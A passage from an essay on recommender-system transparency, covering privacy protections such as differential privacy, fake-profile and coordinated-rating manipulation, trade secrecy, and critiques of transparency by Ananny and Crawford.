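The simplest remedy is to describe people as a group. "People with ratings like yours enjoyed this film" does not expose Ben, but it leaves out how many people there were, how closely their ratings matched yours, and that Cara disliked the film.

Combined figures can still leak information when they change, as the related-items lists did. Calandrino and colleagues therefore suggest shortening the lists, because one purchase is more likely to alter the order near the bottom. Most users would lose little. They also suggest updating the lists for unpopular items only a few times a year, which would delay the effect of a surge of interest in an obscure book. Limiting how quickly outsiders can collect data would slow down auditors as well as attackers.

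A service could also give a reason only if a minimum number of people, say ten, support it. Ana has three neighbours, so she would get no reason. In a large catalogue, popular films would easily meet the minimum, but obscure ones often wouldn't. The service would also have to round its figures, because a count that rose from 10 to 11 overnight would reveal that one more person had acted.

Minimum group sizes work even less well for published ratings. The usual rule, k-anonymity, requires each record to match at least k − 1 others on the details an outsider might know. An outsider might know someone's rating of any film, and hardly any two records are alike. Making them match would remove most of the differences in taste that researchers want to study.

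The third remedy is to add random noise. Differential privacy is a formal standard for how much noise is enough:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here D and D′ are two datasets that differ only in one person's data, M is the procedure that uses them, and S is any set of possible results. If ε is 1 and δ is close to zero, no result is more than about 2.7 times as likely with Ben's data as without it. An observer therefore learns little about Ben from the result. A smaller ε gives stronger protection.

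How much a service can explain depends partly on where it adds noise. As Parsarad and Wagner (2025) explain in *Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems*, when a service adds noise to finished recommendations, each query weakens privacy. More queries therefore require more noise, which may eventually make the results useless. Every answer to "why this film?" would count as another query. If the service adds noise while training the model, the privacy guarantee covers the trained model. The service could then calculate explanations from that model and Ana's own history without revealing anything more about other people.

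Those explanations would be faithful, but the recommender they describe would be less accurate. Parsarad and Wagner tested four models on film ratings and Yelp reviews. With ε at about 1, a neural network lost less than 10 percent of its accuracy. Two forms of matrix factorisation lost more, especially for people with niche tastes, who already tend to get worse predictions.

Müllner and colleagues reduce this loss of accuracy by adding noise only to the ratings of people whom the system often uses as neighbours. Their system also reuses the same neighbours where it can, so fewer people need protection. It was more accurate than a version that added noise to everybody's ratings. However, relying on the same few people probably makes users' influence on recommendations even more unequal.

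Although privacy is therefore a strong reason not to describe individual neighbours, it gives the service little reason not to tell Ana about herself. A "what if" explanation, for example, mentions only her own ratings. If the service displays predicted ratings, she could find the same figures by deleting a rating and looking again.

### Fake profiles

Suppose a rival distributor wants to keep film D away from people like Ana. It opens an account, copies her ratings of films A, B and C, and gives film D a 1. The fake account is a perfect match for her, so her predicted rating for film D falls from 4.4 to 3.4. A second fake account lowers it to 2.9.

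In a large service, attackers need many more accounts and seldom know a particular person's ratings. They often give top ratings to very popular items so that their accounts resemble those of many real users. Item-based systems are harder to manipulate, though not immune. Services can look for groups of suspiciously similar accounts and ignore their ratings.

X cited "security reasons" for withholding its weights in January 2026, then published them in August. The argument has some merit, but how much depends on what a company discloses. The attack on film D requires knowing only that the service compares people's ratings, which any textbook explains. Exact settings would help an attacker estimate how many accounts to open. The rules for detecting fake accounts would help an attacker much more, and users don't need them to understand their recommendations.

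Secrecy also hinders ordinary users more than professional manipulators, who can run hundreds of accounts and learn by experiment, while an ordinary user has one feed and has to guess. The claim that publishing weights leads to more manipulation is plausible but unproven. A proper test would compare the amount of manipulation before and after a disclosure such as X's.

### Users who act together

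Some ordinary users also try to change what other people see. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) surveyed 100 people who use platforms with recommendations and found that 32 had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds. On TikTok, readers have organised to interact more with books by marginalised authors, which they believe the algorithm suppresses.

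Fedorova and colleagues use a mathematical model to show how users can improve recommendations by deliberately changing their ratings. Their recommender resembles matrix factorisation and keeps only the strongest patterns in the ratings. Suppose two patterns of mainstream taste have strengths of 10 and 8, a niche pattern has a strength of 3, and the system discards anything below 5. People with the niche taste will then get mainstream recommendations. If enough mainstream users deliberately give one niche item a high rating, they can raise the niche pattern's strength to 6, and the system will keep it. If they overdo it, the system will misclassify them as niche users. Under the model's conditions, some niche users get better recommendations and nobody gets worse ones. A platform that profits from engagement also gains, because the mainstream users who take part interact more.

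The researchers also simulated such a campaign with data from the book site Goodreads. They trained a language model to choose two of four books for each reader, then retrained it after altering the records of 80 percent of the people who read popular books. The altered records showed each person shelving one of ten rarely recommended books and reading more by some of the same authors. After retraining, the system recommended Edwidge Danticat's book to 14 of the 15 test readers who had actually shelved it, up from 1 before, while overall accuracy hardly changed.

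Few real campaigns could recruit 80 percent of mainstream readers, and choosing from four books is much easier than choosing from a full catalogue. But the simulated readers followed a simple rule without making precise calculations. Fedorova and colleagues also prove that their more exact strategy tolerates some error in what the group knows about the system. Keeping details secret may therefore do little to stop coordinated action by readers or by a network of bots. Telling the two apart is a harder problem for the platform, because both consist of many accounts deliberately behaving alike.

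### Trade secrets

Commercial secrecy is the first of Burrell's three sources of opacity, and companies apply it selectively. Engineers at Amazon, Netflix, YouTube and Instagram have described their systems in print, and Amazon also patented its method, which required a public description. Companies guard their users' records, trained models and current settings more closely, and a competitor could not reconstruct these from a paper.

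Some have published surprisingly detailed output as well. When Calandrino and colleagues did their study, LibraryThing displayed the exact number of members who owned both of two books. Hunch, a recommendation site, gave all its users access to the full table of relations between items. Those disclosures were evidently acceptable commercially, but they put users' privacy at risk. Much of what Ana wants to know would endanger neither:

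| What a company might protect | What it could still tell Ana |
|---|---|
| Other users' records | That the recommendation depends on other people's behaviour, and roughly how many people were involved |
| The trained model | Which of her own actions made the most difference |
| The exact weights | Which responses the feed tries to predict, in order of importance |
| Rules for detecting spam | That it has limited one of her posts, and how to appeal |

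A competitor could learn something by collecting many explanations of recommendations, but it can already learn a lot from the recommendations themselves. Trade secrecy is therefore a fairly good reason not to publish a trained model, but a poor reason to refuse to explain a recommendation. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

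### The limits of seeing

Even if a company overcame all these obstacles, its users might be no better off. *Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) criticises the assumption that people who can see inside a system will understand it and be able to control it. It describes ten limits of transparency, several of which apply directly to recommenders.

One obstacle is that exposure changes a company's behaviour only if the company is vulnerable to shame or somebody has the power to penalise it. If nothing changes, people may become more cynical, as Chung suspected of young Americans who knew more about algorithms. Ananny and Crawford also object that transparency leaves the work to individuals, who must find the information, interpret it and decide what to do. They add that disclosure can hide things, as when an organisation releases so many records that nobody can find the important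 ones. A system that keeps learning will also soon differ from any published snapshot of it.

Ananny and Crawford's deeper objection is that a recommender includes the people who use it, the staff who adjust it and the company's commercial aims as well as its code, so even a complete view of the software would show only one part. They propose looking across the whole system instead of only inside it. They also point to a tradition in education in which people learn about complex systems by changing something and watching what happens. Unlike a help page, a "what if" explanation gives users a little of this experience.

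Defenders of transparency accept many of these points but draw a different conclusion. Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, argue that algorithms cannot be held accountable without a critical audience. That audience doesn't have to include every user. Most people on X will never read its code, but they can benefit when auditors do. *Socially meaningful transparency in data-based systems* (2023) builds on Ananny and Crawford's suggestion that the limits can be "openings" for something better. Drawing on the difficulties its researchers had in writing accounts of data systems for public services, it proposes accounts that are relevant and useful to different groups.

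Ananny and Crawford argue convincingly against stopping at disclosure, but their argument is a much weaker reason to disclose less, and they acknowledge that holding a system accountable may require access to its code. The Dutch case against Meta supports both points. Instagram users could see that the app kept returning them to the profiled feed, but nothing changed until Bits of Freedom went to court. The organisation could bring its case because the problem was visible from outside, whereas a change in how much weight the ranking gives to replies would not have been.
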